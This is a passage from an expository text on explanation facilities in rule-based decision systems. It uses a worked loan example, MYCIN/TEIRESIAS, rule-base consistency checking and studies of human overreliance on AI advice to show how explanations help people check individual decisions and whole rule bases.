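*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds programs of readable rules to predict a patient's outcome from clinical data. The method first collects and stores two sets of evidence about every variable. The statistical set consists of averages, the proportion of missing values, and the strength and direction of the link with the outcome. A language model produces the other set from the names of the variables and a description of the task. For each variable, it writes a predicted relationship, a medical rationale, a suggested threshold and a confidence of high, medium or low.

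The model then writes a first program from both sets and revises it in small edits after seeing patients the program misclassified. It has to explain every version and comment every branch. In one example using critical-care data, the first version caught about 95 per cent of the positive cases but correctly identified only about 15 per cent of the negatives. The system kept every version with its rationale and eventually selected the tenth as a better balance.

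This looks like XPLAIN's record of its own development, except that XPLAIN generated its code from its principles. Here the model writes the code, the comment and the confidence label, and nothing forces the comment to match the code. For example, a revision might lower an age threshold from 65 to 62 because that corrects a few training cases, while the comment still cites the frailty of older patients, which is true but is not why the threshold is 62. The automatic checks cover matters such as valid syntax and undefined names, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not establish whether the medical rationale is correct.

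These texts are candidate justifications, and a clinician has to accept or reject each one. Keeping the statistics and the model's medical claims in separate tables helps with this, because a simple program could compare them and list every variable that the model links to higher risk but the data link to lower risk. A lender that had a model draft the "cause" entry for R1 could run the same comparison against its past loans, then ask the credit committee to add a name and date to any explanation that passed.

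## Using an explanation to check one decision

A rule with a carefully reviewed reason can still give bad advice about a particular applicant. Somebody may have entered a fact wrongly, or the rule's author may not have anticipated the case. A loan officer can use the explanation to check for both problems in five steps.

1. Confirm the inputs. Find the facts that the advice rests on and compare each one with its original document.
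2. Follow the rules that fired, from the advice down to those facts, and check each comparison on the way.
3. Ask WHY NOT about the answer that seemed likely before the system gave its advice.
4. Judge whether each rule fits this case, using the reason stored with the rule.
5. Accept the advice or override it, and record why.

The first two steps need only care and a calculator, but the fourth needs someone who knows lending.

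### One wrong figure in the loan case

Suppose a clerk leaves out a zero and enters the applicant's monthly debt payments as 135 instead of 1,350. The engine calculates a debt burden of 0.045, so R1 fails. R2 still fires because she has been in her job for 8 months and has no guarantor, but R3 also requires a high debt burden, so it fails. R4 fires because her debt burden is not high and she has no missed payments, and the system advises approval.

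HOW prints R4 and, below it, the comparison of 0.045 with 0.40. The officer has to check only three facts, an income of 3,000, payments of 135 and no missed payments, because the job and the guarantor played no part in the approval. The bank statement shows payments of 1,350, so the ratio is 0.45, which is above 0.40. The officer has to look at the statement itself, because the form on the screen contains the clerk's figure, as the trace does.

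The second step reveals no error, since 135 is 0.045 of 3,000. The trace fully meets Moore and Paris's fidelity requirement, which concerns what the system did with the facts it had. The size of the margin doesn't help either. The approval looks very safe because payments would have to rise from 135 to more than 1,200 before R1 fired. A wide margin protects a decision against small errors, such as an out-of-date payslip, but a missing zero changes a figure tenfold.

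An officer who skipped the bank statement can still catch the wrong entry at the third step. Most people at the loan desk would expect a referral for someone with a new job and no guarantor. WHY NOT shows that R3 failed because the debt burden is not high, and HOW then traces this to 0.045 and the entry of 135. The officer should check a figure that low against the statement. Once the officer corrects the entry and reruns the whole case, R1 and R3 fire and the advice changes to a referral.

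The fourth step may still change what the officer does with that advice. According to the record attached to R1, the rule's reason does not hold for debts that end within a few months. Suppose 600 of the 1,350 goes to a car loan with two instalments left. After that her payments will be 750, or 0.25 of her income, so the reason for R1 hardly applies to her. The reason for R2 still does, because her job is just as new.

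Some lenders might let the officer set R1 aside and approve the loan. Here the referral already sends the case to someone with more authority, so the officer can accept it and add a note about the car loan. The record should include the original entry and its correction, the wording of the rules on that day, the officer's name, and a reason that a colleague can check, such as "600 of the payments ends in two months" rather than "officer's judgement". The lender may also need this record if it has a legal duty to tell the applicant why it refused her.

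Experienced staff do this kind of checking when they distrust a rule. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, recorded loan professionals using a system that analysed a company's accounts. The system concluded that the company accepted low asset turnover (sales relative to assets) in return for a higher profit margin. One professional agreed that the turnover was low but called the conclusion dangerous, because a better product could explain the margin and the turnover might be "just bad management". Comparing the figures with the accounts would not have revealed the problem, because the figures were right and only the link between them was doubtful.

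An officer who follows all five steps can still miss a fact that the rules don't cover. If the applicant's employer has just announced that it is closing, R1 to R5 don't use that information, so it won't appear in any trace and the officer has to supply it.

### Acceptance, accuracy and detection

Whether explanations help people check decisions better depends on which outcome is measured. Experiments have measured three that are easy to confuse. Acceptance is how often people follow the advice, accuracy is how often their final decision is right, and detection is how often they reject wrong advice. Overreliance is a failure of detection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

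For a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, simple arithmetic connects the three. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is right, f the share of right advice that people follow, and c the share of wrong advice that they reject. Then

acceptance = a f + (1 − a)(1 − c)

accuracy = a f + (1 − a) c.

An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow advice raises f and lowers c, so acceptance rises. Accuracy may rise too if the advice is usually right, even though people catch fewer of its mistakes.

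*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share who corrected wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The table applies these rates to 100 decisions, assuming the advice is right in 80 of them.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
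|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Wrong advice corrected, out of 20 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 63.9 | 67.2 |

Accuracy improves by 3.3 decisions in 100, but detection does not improve. If the rates had been the same but the advice had been right in fewer than about 33 cases out of 100, explanations would have made the decisions worse. A lender that measures only accuracy while its rules are good may therefore believe that its officers are checking the advice, and discover that they aren't when a rule goes wrong.

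### Experiments with auditors, insolvency staff and lenders

Most of the early experiments with professionals measured their acceptance of a system's advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated system that diagnosed problems in an audit and offered trace, justification and strategic explanations. Explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

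That is a good reason to write justifications for users who do not accept sound advice. It is weaker evidence that justifications help users check a decision, because a change in belief counts as a success whether or not the conclusion is sound. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify. Lending is one such field, since a bad loan may take years to become apparent. In these fields it is also hardest to tell whether users understand a conclusion or have only been persuaded of it. Twenty auditors are also a small group for comparing three kinds of explanation.

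A larger experiment used a fully working system and a complex judgement task with insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 senior or junior staff. Participants were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when it had an explanation facility. Partners and managers who used feedback explanations followed the recommendation more, and the effect grew with the number they used. This shows that experts respond to explanations too, though they chose how many to open, and those who opened the most may already have taken the system more seriously. This experiment also measured agreement with the system.

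Nah and Benbasat tested group decisions, which are common in commercial lending. Their system, FINALYZER, was a simulation built from the recorded reasoning of six senior financial analysts. Eighteen lending professionals, with an average of 13 years' experience, and 27 business students with accounting training assessed a loan application from a fictional company. Each person first rated the company alone, from 1 to 10, on six questions, such as its liquidity and the quality of its management. They then agreed on ratings in groups of three with the system's help, and finally rated the company alone again.

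Nah and Benbasat measured how far each group's ratings were from those the six analysts had agreed on. Professionals and students started about equally far away. After using the system, the professionals' groups were 6.8 points away in total and the students' groups 4.9, or about 1.1 and 0.8 points per question. The system had moved the students 4.3 points closer but the professionals only 1.7, and the smaller change could have been chance (p = 0.07). The students also agreed more with one another and rated the system more useful, at 5.5 out of 7 against 4.7.

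On this evidence, FINALYZER helped beginners more. But the analysts whose ratings served as the right answers also supplied the system's reasoning, so the score comes close to measuring how far users accepted the system's conclusions. The professional who objected to the conclusion about asset turnover may have been right, but a rating based on that objection would have moved the group's judgement away from the analysts'. Every group also had the explanations, so this experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the system's analyses. Nah and Benbasat cite their own earlier work, in which the explanations caused most of the shift in groups' judgements. The study covered only one company and six groups of professionals.

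They also review research on whether a second person helps. In a 1999 experiment by Nah, Mao and Benbasat, groups of novices using a system did better than novices using it alone and groups without it. In another, by Dasgupta and colleagues, a system did not improve novice groups' performance, satisfaction or confidence.

### When the advice is wrong

To measure whether people detect wrong advice, researchers have to give it to them on purpose. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues did this with if-then explanations in *Evaluating XAI* (2021). Their 45 volunteers, who did not have diabetes, imagined having type 1 and chose insulin doses with a fictional adviser's help. Each case described three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and the temperature. One group received only the advice. A second group also saw the rule behind it, contrasted with the rule for the other dose. A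 third group saw the advice with similar past cases instead of rules.

The adviser had small errors in its rules. It lowered the dose for more than 20 minutes of exercise when the correct limit was 17, and raised it above 31 °C when the correct limit was 26, so it was right in only two-thirds of the cases. The volunteers had 18 practice cases with feedback, where they could learn when the adviser failed, and then 30 test cases.

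Participants who saw rules followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.049), and past cases were at least as persuasive (p < 0.001). Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the number of correct decisions. The result for rules is fragile because it depends on excluding one participant in that group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and each group had only about 15 people. With so few people, the experiment also cannot rule out a small benefit or harm to accuracy.

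Even so, the experiment shows why reading a rule is a poor way to find a mistake in it. The wrong limit of 20 minutes was on the screen, but it looks as sensible as 17. Several participants said that the explanations lacked a causal reason. Loan officers who have a record of the reasons behind R1 are better placed to find a mistake than these volunteers, though nobody in the experiment had such a record, so it did not test whether one helps.

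In a companion experiment, another 45 people used an adviser that was always right. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, which the second step of the check requires, but they were no better at predicting the advice in new cases. They also believed they understood the system better, but across all participants this belief did not correlate significantly with either test score.

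*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of predictions about business processes and also found that confidence rose while accuracy did not. When the study presented the system as highly accurate, participants who received rule-based explanations made 2.27 correct decisions out of 4 before they saw the explanations and 2.23 afterwards. Their agreement with the predictions rose from 3.13 to 3.30 out of 4, and their confidence rose from 3.88 to 4.07.

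Explanations that are not made of rules have had similar effects. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their first answer for the AI's. With text explanations, participants who had no experience of AI switched 76.7 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The explanations therefore gave them very little help in deciding when to switch. In two medical studies described in *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not undo the loss of accuracy that biased recommendations caused among clinicians, and written explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

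Explanations worded fluently by a language model may make matters worse for people without training. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which lay people and primary care physicians judged pictures of skin lesions. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 per cent if they saw only the diagnosis and by 21.1 per cent if they also read an explanation. The physicians were less easily swayed. Explanations did not make them more accurate than the diagnosis alone did, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

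Expertise reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and the readers knew they were in a study, so these figures may not carry over exactly to hospitals. A loan officer whose system has been right for months is in much the same position as the radiologists were after the first 10 mammograms.

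Asking staff whether they trust the system would not show whether they accept its wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants said they trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A lender can find out which group its officers resemble only by including some wrong advice on purpose and counting how often they accept it.

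### Making a mistake visible

Explanations can still help people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) varied how easy it was to see a mistake in an AI's suggested route. Participants were given the route and an explanation that traced it. In the version that made mistakes plainest, the program highlighted in blue any point where the route crossed a wall. The more obvious the explanation made the mistake, the less people relied on the wrong answer, and they did not overrely when they knew that the AI was wrong. Only 15 people saw the highlighted version, compared with 85 in each main condition.

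A route that crosses a wall is easier to recognise as an error than a wrong debt payment, because everyone knows that routes cannot cross walls. To make a wrong payment as easy to spot, the loan system has to show something that contradicts it. It could print the clerk's entry of 135 beside the 1,350 from a credit agency's report and highlight the difference. That would complete most of the first step, and the officer would only have to decide which figure to believe.

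Accuracy can improve in practice too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested several kinds of explained advice against the Centor score, a short checklist of symptoms. Participants rated their understanding of the AI system no higher than their understanding of the checklist, and significantly lower with two of the three kinds of information. So accuracy can improve even when people don't feel they understand the advice better, and some of the improvement may have come from better advice rather than from the way the system explained it.

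Another approach is to make people think about the case before they see the advice. In a loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each applicant from eleven features, such as income and credit history. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction and explanation. Recording the first answer also lets a lender tell whether the system misled an officer or the officer would have made the same mistake alone.

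Earlier research found that people follow wrong advice less often once they have committed to an answer. Adding WHY NOT, so that an officer who expected a referral reads why the system approved the loan, may remove that benefit. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested something similar. When the explanation addressed the participant's own choice and argued that the AI's was better, the benefit seemed to disappear, and overreliance was about the same as with ordinary explanations. The likely reason is that an argument aimed at one's own answer is more persuasive.

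The loan case has the same danger. When the officer asks WHY NOT, the answer is that R3 failed because the debt burden is not high. This answer is direct and true, but it would lead the officer to drop a correct doubt. The question is useful only if the officer traces the reasoning back through R1 to the entry of 135. A facility could help by ending every WHY NOT answer with the facts the reasoning started from and the document each came from.

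### Whether anyone opens the explanation

An optional explanation helps only the officers who open it. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments, most of them with knowledge-based systems, and found that explanations matter to users when they see something odd in the output, want to learn, or lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. In recordings of people thinking aloud as they used a financial-analysis system, users also asked for explanations when something in the output looked wrong and they had trouble making sense of it.

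Asking for an explanation only when a decision is surprising saves time, but it is a poor way to catch errors because the dangerous mistakes look normal. An officer is unlikely to question an approval for an applicant with no missed payments. The lender therefore cannot leave the choice of cases entirely to its officers. It could require the full check on every approval above a certain sum and on a random 5% of the rest.

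Gregor and Benbasat conclude that people will not use explanations that take too much work to get. They recommend showing explanations automatically if this does not get in the way, and through links otherwise. They also recommend text about the specific case rather than general text, and explanations that justify the knowledge they offer. Gregor and Benbasat expect such justification to increase trust and agreement. The experiments with wrong advice show that more agreement helps only when the advice is good.

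In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, Everett (1994) tested whether the effort of requesting an explanation matters. In the study, 260 students used a simulated expert system to match products to manufacturing processes. Some versions showed explanations automatically and others on request. The results differed, and Everett suggested that having to press even one key may affect whether people look at an explanation. Justifications improved the students' opinion of almost everything, including features the justifications did not affect, such as ease of use, so satisfaction surveys are a doubtful guide to how well an explanation works.

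How much people use explanations also depends on the kind of work. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) describes a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when a problem needed contributions from both the person and the system, especially if they had already explored the explanations in a guided stage. People who used more explanations also solved the problems better, although this may be because more capable users were more inclined to look at them. A lender could try this by leaving some judgement to the loan officer, such as how secure the applicant's job is, and by having new staff open every type of explanation on a practice case.

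Different staff want explanations at different times. In the insolvency experiment, the less experienced professionals made more use of feedforward explanations, while partners and managers preferred to ask afterwards how the system had reached its conclusion. Beginners also asked more often for definitions, and experts for procedures. At the loan desk, a trainee would need a note beside the debt payments box on whether rent counts, which might prevent a wrong entry. An experienced officer would mainly need the HOW explanation.

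How much to print is less settled. *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) examines whether explanations reduce overreliance on clinical advice. According to van der Waa and colleagues' summary, explanations with too many factors led people to rely too much on the system, while those with too few led them to rely too much on their own judgement. A long trace may persuade people simply because it looks thorough.

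*Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?* (Mombini, Tulu and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment on explanation length using a smartphone app for chronic wounds. The app recommends continuing the treatment, asking a specialist to change it, or referring the patient. Its full explanation is an if-then rule that lists the wound's position on the sole of the foot, the absence of dead tissue and the wound's size, and concludes that the patient must keep weight off the wound. The short version gives only the main conditions, for example that someone recently cleaned the wound and took the pressure off it. Mombini and colleagues predicted that nurses with little wound experience would prefer the full rule and specialists the short one, and planned to recruit at least 30 clinicians. *Design and Development of a Clinical Decision Support System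 Using Machine Learning* (2024), a dissertation on such an app, reports a usability test with six nurses, too few to show whether the prediction is right.

The wound app also has a problem that changing the length of its explanations would not fix. Its recommendations come from a machine-learning model, but its explanations use features taken from published care guidelines. An explanation looks like a trace, but a nurse who checked every condition in it would be checking the guideline, and the model might have based its recommendation on something else in the photograph.

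At the loan desk, where the rules make the decision, the system could automatically show one line with every piece of advice, such as "Approve: debt payments of 135 are 4.5 per cent of income; no missed payments in 24 months", and link to the full trace. The line is short enough for an officer to read every time, and it includes the figure that the clerk got wrong.

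## Using explanations to check the whole rule base

When an officer overrides bad advice that came from a faulty rule, only that applicant benefits, and the system will repeat the advice for every similar applicant until somebody repairs the rule. Finding the fault is harder for the builder than for the officer, because it may be in any of several hundred rules or come from a missing rule. Davis designed TEIRESIAS partly to guide that search, so that a medical expert who could not program could correct MYCIN directly.

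### Tracing a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session from December 1975. MYCIN has just named two likely organisms in a patient with bacteria in the blood, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert accepts *E. coli*, rejects *Pseudomonas*, and enters two organisms that MYCIN should have named, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus*. The expert can look for the cause of these three errors alone, postpone the search, or have TEIRESIAS guide it, and chooses to have TEIRESIAS guide it.

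1. TEIRESIAS starts with the conclusion that should not be there and displays the rule behind it. Rule 184 gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod and its category is unknown.
2. The program prompts the expert to judge the rule. The expert confirms that it is correct but should have failed for this patient, and picks the clause that should have been false, the one about the unknown category.
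3. The program prompts for the right category, which is Enterobacteriaceae. It then lists only the rules that could have concluded this, with a star beside the clause that stopped each one. Rule 116 needs an unknown gram stain, and this patient's was known. Rule 50 needs an infection caught in hospital, and this one was not.
4. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired. The rule base must therefore lack a rule, and TEIRESIAS offers to take one.

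By this point the expert has a narrow question to answer. Davis contrasts it with asking a physician what a program should know about patients in general, a question few people could answer well.

The expert types the new rule in English: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS looks for keywords and has no grammar, so it turns the two conditions into four. It prints its version, and the expert deletes the extra conditions and corrects the others. The program then compares the rule with the existing rules about category. Those that include the site and the infection usually also include how the organism entered the body, so the program proposes adding that condition and fills in the gut, the route in this patient, and the expert accepts.

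Finally, TEIRESIAS prompts for a reason for the change, stores it, and reruns the whole consultation with the saved answers. The new run has none of the three errors. Rule 184 now fails because the category is known, and another rule that needs the category fires and identifies the two missing organisms.

The same procedure would find the accidental deletion of R1 from the loan rules. An officer rejects the program's approval of an applicant who spends 0.45 of her income on debt. The program shows R4. The officer confirms that rule and picks "debt burden is not high" as the clause that should have failed. The program then searches for rules that can conclude "high" and finds none.

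Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN, so one rule was certain to be enough to repair it. He recommends the method for the later stages of building, when one or two rules may be all that is missing. The condition about the gut is also a weak point. It guarantees that the new rule will fire for this patient, but nobody in the session considered whether the rule should also cover patients whose infection entered another way. The suggestion came from a pattern in only six rules, and Davis acknowledges that such suggestions will mislead if the existing rules are wrong or untypical.

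### Checking the combinations that no case has reached

TEIRESIAS needs an expert to notice a wrong answer. A trace covers one case, so it cannot reveal a fault in rules that the case did not use, or rules that conflict only for a kind of applicant nobody has tried. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a sound rule base. For ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford physicians on patients in cancer treatment trials, they wrote a program that checks the rules without running any cases.

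The checker sorts the rules into groups that settle the same question in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. For each group it collects every fact that the conditions mention and tabulates all the combinations of their values. It then looks for four things:

- Conflict: two rules fire in the same situation and give different answers.
- Redundancy: two rules fire in the same situation and give the same answer.
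- Subsumption: two rules give the same answer, but one has extra conditions, so the other always fires when it does.
- Missing rules: no rule fires in some situation.

The loan rules base each decision on three facts: whether the applicant's debt burden is high, whether their income is insecure, and whether they have missed no payments, one, or at least two. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.

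| Debt burden | Income | Missed payments | Rules that fire | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Insecure | None | R3 | Refer |
| High | Insecure | One | R3 | Refer |
| High | Insecure | Two or more | R3, R5 | Refer and decline |
| High | Not insecure | None | – | None |
| High | Not insecure | One | – | None |
| High | Not insecure | Two or more | R5 | Decline |
| Not high | Insecure | None | R4 | Approve |
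| Not high | Insecure | One | – | None |
| Not high | Insecure | Two or more | R5 | Decline |
| Not high | Not insecure | None | R4 | Approve |
| Not high | Not insecure | One | – | None |
| Not high | Not insecure | Two or more | R5 | Decline |

Seven combinations get one answer, one gets two and four get none.

The conflict affects applicants with heavy debts, insecure income and at least two missed payments. If the engine tries R3 first and stops at the first answer, it refers the case without prompting for missed payments. The trace of that referral looks sound, and a senior officer may lend to someone R5 would have declined. If the engine tries every rule, it prints both answers and leaves the officer to choose.

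The system gives no advice on cases that fall into the gaps. It approves an applicant with three years in her job, a clean record and debt payments of 1,200 out of an income of 3,000. If her payments are 1,230, or 0.41 of her income, it finishes without any advice, and HOW has no conclusion to trace. WHY NOT still reports that R4 failed on debt burden, which an officer could easily read as a reason for refusal, though the rule base has no rule for refusing her. Anybody with low debts and one missed payment also gets no advice. Two officers may handle such cases differently, and software that fills in letters automatically might treat "not approved" as "declined".

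Repairing the table takes lending decisions as well as logic. The lender can end the conflict by adding "fewer than two missed payments" to R3. Referring all four missing combinations to a senior officer would close the gaps, but income would then not affect any of the 12 answers, and officers would ask about jobs and guarantors unnecessarily. If the lender instead approves people with high debts, secure income and a clean record, R2 still matters. A checker can flag conditions that don't affect the answers. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert system shell that searches for these unnecessary conditions as well as the faults that the ONCOCIN checker found. It also finds circular chains, such as a rule that counts income as secure when debts are manageable alongside one that counts debts as manageable when income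 is secure.

A case with only one answer in the table may still have the wrong answer. R4 does not test income, so the system approves a person with low debts and a clean record who started work last week and has no guarantor. The checker does not flag this case, and only the credit committee can say whether it intended the approval.

Suwa and colleagues ran their checker while they were building ONCOCIN. It proposed rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts, generally because somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong context. The published example, on the dose of the drug Cytoxan, has eight combinations. Two rules conflict on one of them, and two combinations have no rule. The specialists also found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules.

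Some apparent faults are harmless. The rule base doesn't need a rule for pregnant men, and a default rule can overlap with others because it runs only when they fail. The checker therefore displays possible errors and lets a person decide whether they are real. One proposed rule covered a combination that made no medical sense, and while discussing it the team realized that several yes-or-no facts were different values of a single fact.

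The method suits rules like the lender's, whose facts are certain and mutually exclusive. A system with certainty factors can assign partial certainty to several identities for the same organism, so several rows of the table may apply to one patient. Redundant rules also do more harm in such a system, because they count the same evidence twice. Table size is another limit, since ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 rows. The ONCOCIN checker had to split large tables by holding some facts constant.

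### Testing where a limit lies

The table treats every ratio above 0.40 alike, so it says nothing about whether 0.40 is the right limit. Comparing similar cases on either side of it can help with that. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, built comparisons into an explanation facility for people who maintain rules. They added it to Punya, a tool for making phone apps that includes a small rule engine. Besides the full trace, it offers three kinds of explanation:

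- A contextual explanation gives only the last rule and its facts.
- A contrastive explanation lists how two cases with different outcomes differ.
- A counterfactual explanation finds the most similar approved case and lists what would have to change to match it.

The example is also a loan decision. Alex earns $5,000 a month, pays $2,000 towards debts, has a credit score of 680 and is not eligible. Charlie has the same income, pays $1,000, has a score of 700 and is eligible. The trace prints the rule that excluded Alex, which applies to any debt-to-income ratio above 0.349999. Whoever maintains the rule can see from this threshold that a ratio of exactly 0.35 fails, which would conflict with a policy document that allows "up to 35 per cent".

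The comparisons are less exact. The contrastive explanation lists the credit scores among the differences, although Alex's score was not the reason for the refusal. The counterfactual explanation uses Charlie's payments of $1,000, but payments just below $1,750 would stop the rule in the trace from firing. An engineer would learn more about the limit by running two invented applicants, one paying $1,740 and the other $1,760.

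Seneviratne and colleagues present their work as among the first to use explanations for refining rules, a claim that overlooks TEIRESIAS. Their facility does go further in one respect, because it can compare two cases, while TEIRESIAS worked on only one at a time. It is not known whether this helps people find more faults. The demonstration has three applicants and four rules, and they plan to run user studies in future work.

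### Rerunning cases with agreed answers

A rule added to MYCIN to fix one problem could interact with existing rules and cause errors in cases the system had handled correctly for months. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team's guide to testing expert systems, recommends keeping a library of old cases and running them all through each revised version. EMYCIN, MYCIN's engine without its medical rules, could compare its results with stored correct answers. When a result was wrong, it explained why it had reached that conclusion and why it had missed the correct one, which gave developers a place to start looking for the fault.

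A library of test cases reveals only the faults that change the result of at least one case. O'Leary (1992), in *Audit and Security Issues With Expert Systems*, a research report for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), makes this point about tests meant to detect tampering. Suppose somebody types 0.04 instead of 0.40 in R1, and the lender's only test case is the applicant with a ratio of 0.45. The system refers her under either limit, so the test passes. An applicant with a ratio of 0.30, a secure job and a clean record would expose the error, because the system would give no advice instead of recommending approval.

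The coverage table is a good guide to which cases to store. The lender needs one applicant for each of the 12 rows and a few at the edges of the limits, with ratios of 0.40 and 0.41 and with 11 and 12 months in the job. It should check which rules fired as well as the final advice, since the system can give the right advice by applying the wrong rules.

### Blind comparison with experts

Stored answers are only as good as the judgment of the people who agreed on them, and those people often wrote the rules as well. In medicine, outcomes are not a reliable check either, because patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. The MYCIN team therefore evaluated the program against the opinions of specialists, and needed three attempts to do it well.

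In the earliest study, five infectious disease physicians from Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients and approved just under 75 per cent of it. A later study used ten evaluators, half of them from other centres, and the approval rate was again about 75 per cent. The team had hoped for 90 per cent, but nobody knew what score a human expert would have received. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were more about the proper place of computers in medicine than about the treatment.

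Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had received, put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order, and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere. These evaluators did not know who had written the prescriptions or that one prescriber was a program.

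| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
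| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings over the best specialist and on only ten cases, so the safe conclusion is that its advice on these patients was as good as that of the Stanford specialists. The last column would be a poor measure on its own, because the physicians who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism but in six cases prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

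Any two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 per cent of the time, so probably no one could have scored 90. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, scored the evaluators' own prescriptions by their colleagues' verdicts. The evaluators averaged 70 per cent, and half of them beat MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before settling on their own.

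A comparison like this tests the system's advice but does not locate the faults behind it. In each of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the evaluators wanted a second drug or a different pair. The fault could be in the rules about which organisms to cover or in the code that picked the drugs, and a builder would have to investigate each case to find out.

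A lender could copy the design cheaply by collecting the system's advice and several officers' decisions on 50 past applications, removing the names, and asking experienced officers from another branch to rate them all. The human decisions are the most important part, because without them the lender would not know whether 65 per cent was a good score.

### Recording who changed a rule and why

After a builder repairs a fault, the reason for the repair is easily forgotten. Experts on the MYCIN project sometimes came across a rule that had been in use for a long time and could not see why anyone had written it. TEIRESIAS therefore records the reason for a rule along with its author and date. If a user types INFO 383, it prints that Dr Davis wrote the rule on 18 December 1975, after patient 281's case showed that the system had failed to conclude a category, which let Rule 184 name the wrong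 organism. Anyone who later doubts Rule 383 can run patient 281's case without it to see whether the error returns.

ROSIE, the RAND Corporation's language for building expert systems, treated the history of the knowledge base as part of the explanation. According to Florman, Kipps and colleagues (1986), in *An explanation facility for the ROSIE knowledge engineering language*, an explanation facility typically shows how rules and data were added to the knowledge base, how the system reached a conclusion, why it needs a fact, what a rule or set of rules is for, and why using a rule is justified. Covering data as well as rules is sensible, because a fact loaded from an outdated file can do as much damage as a bad rule.

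The history is most useful to the lender when combined with a log of decisions. Suppose an auditor discovers that R1 contained 0.04 between 3 and 17 May. If the log records which version of the rules was used for each decision, the lender can find everyone whose ratio was between 0.04 and 0.40 in those two weeks. Those with insecure income may have been referred unnecessarily, and those with secure income and a clean record got no advice when they should have got an approval.

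Rule engines still provide such records. Latchfield's *Explainability Reports*, the documentation for the Vulcan rule engine, describes reports that show how the engine evaluated the rules and which facts it used, for debugging and for meeting legal requirements. The developer has to enable auditing when running the rules, so the lender should check that auditing is on before the first real application arrives.

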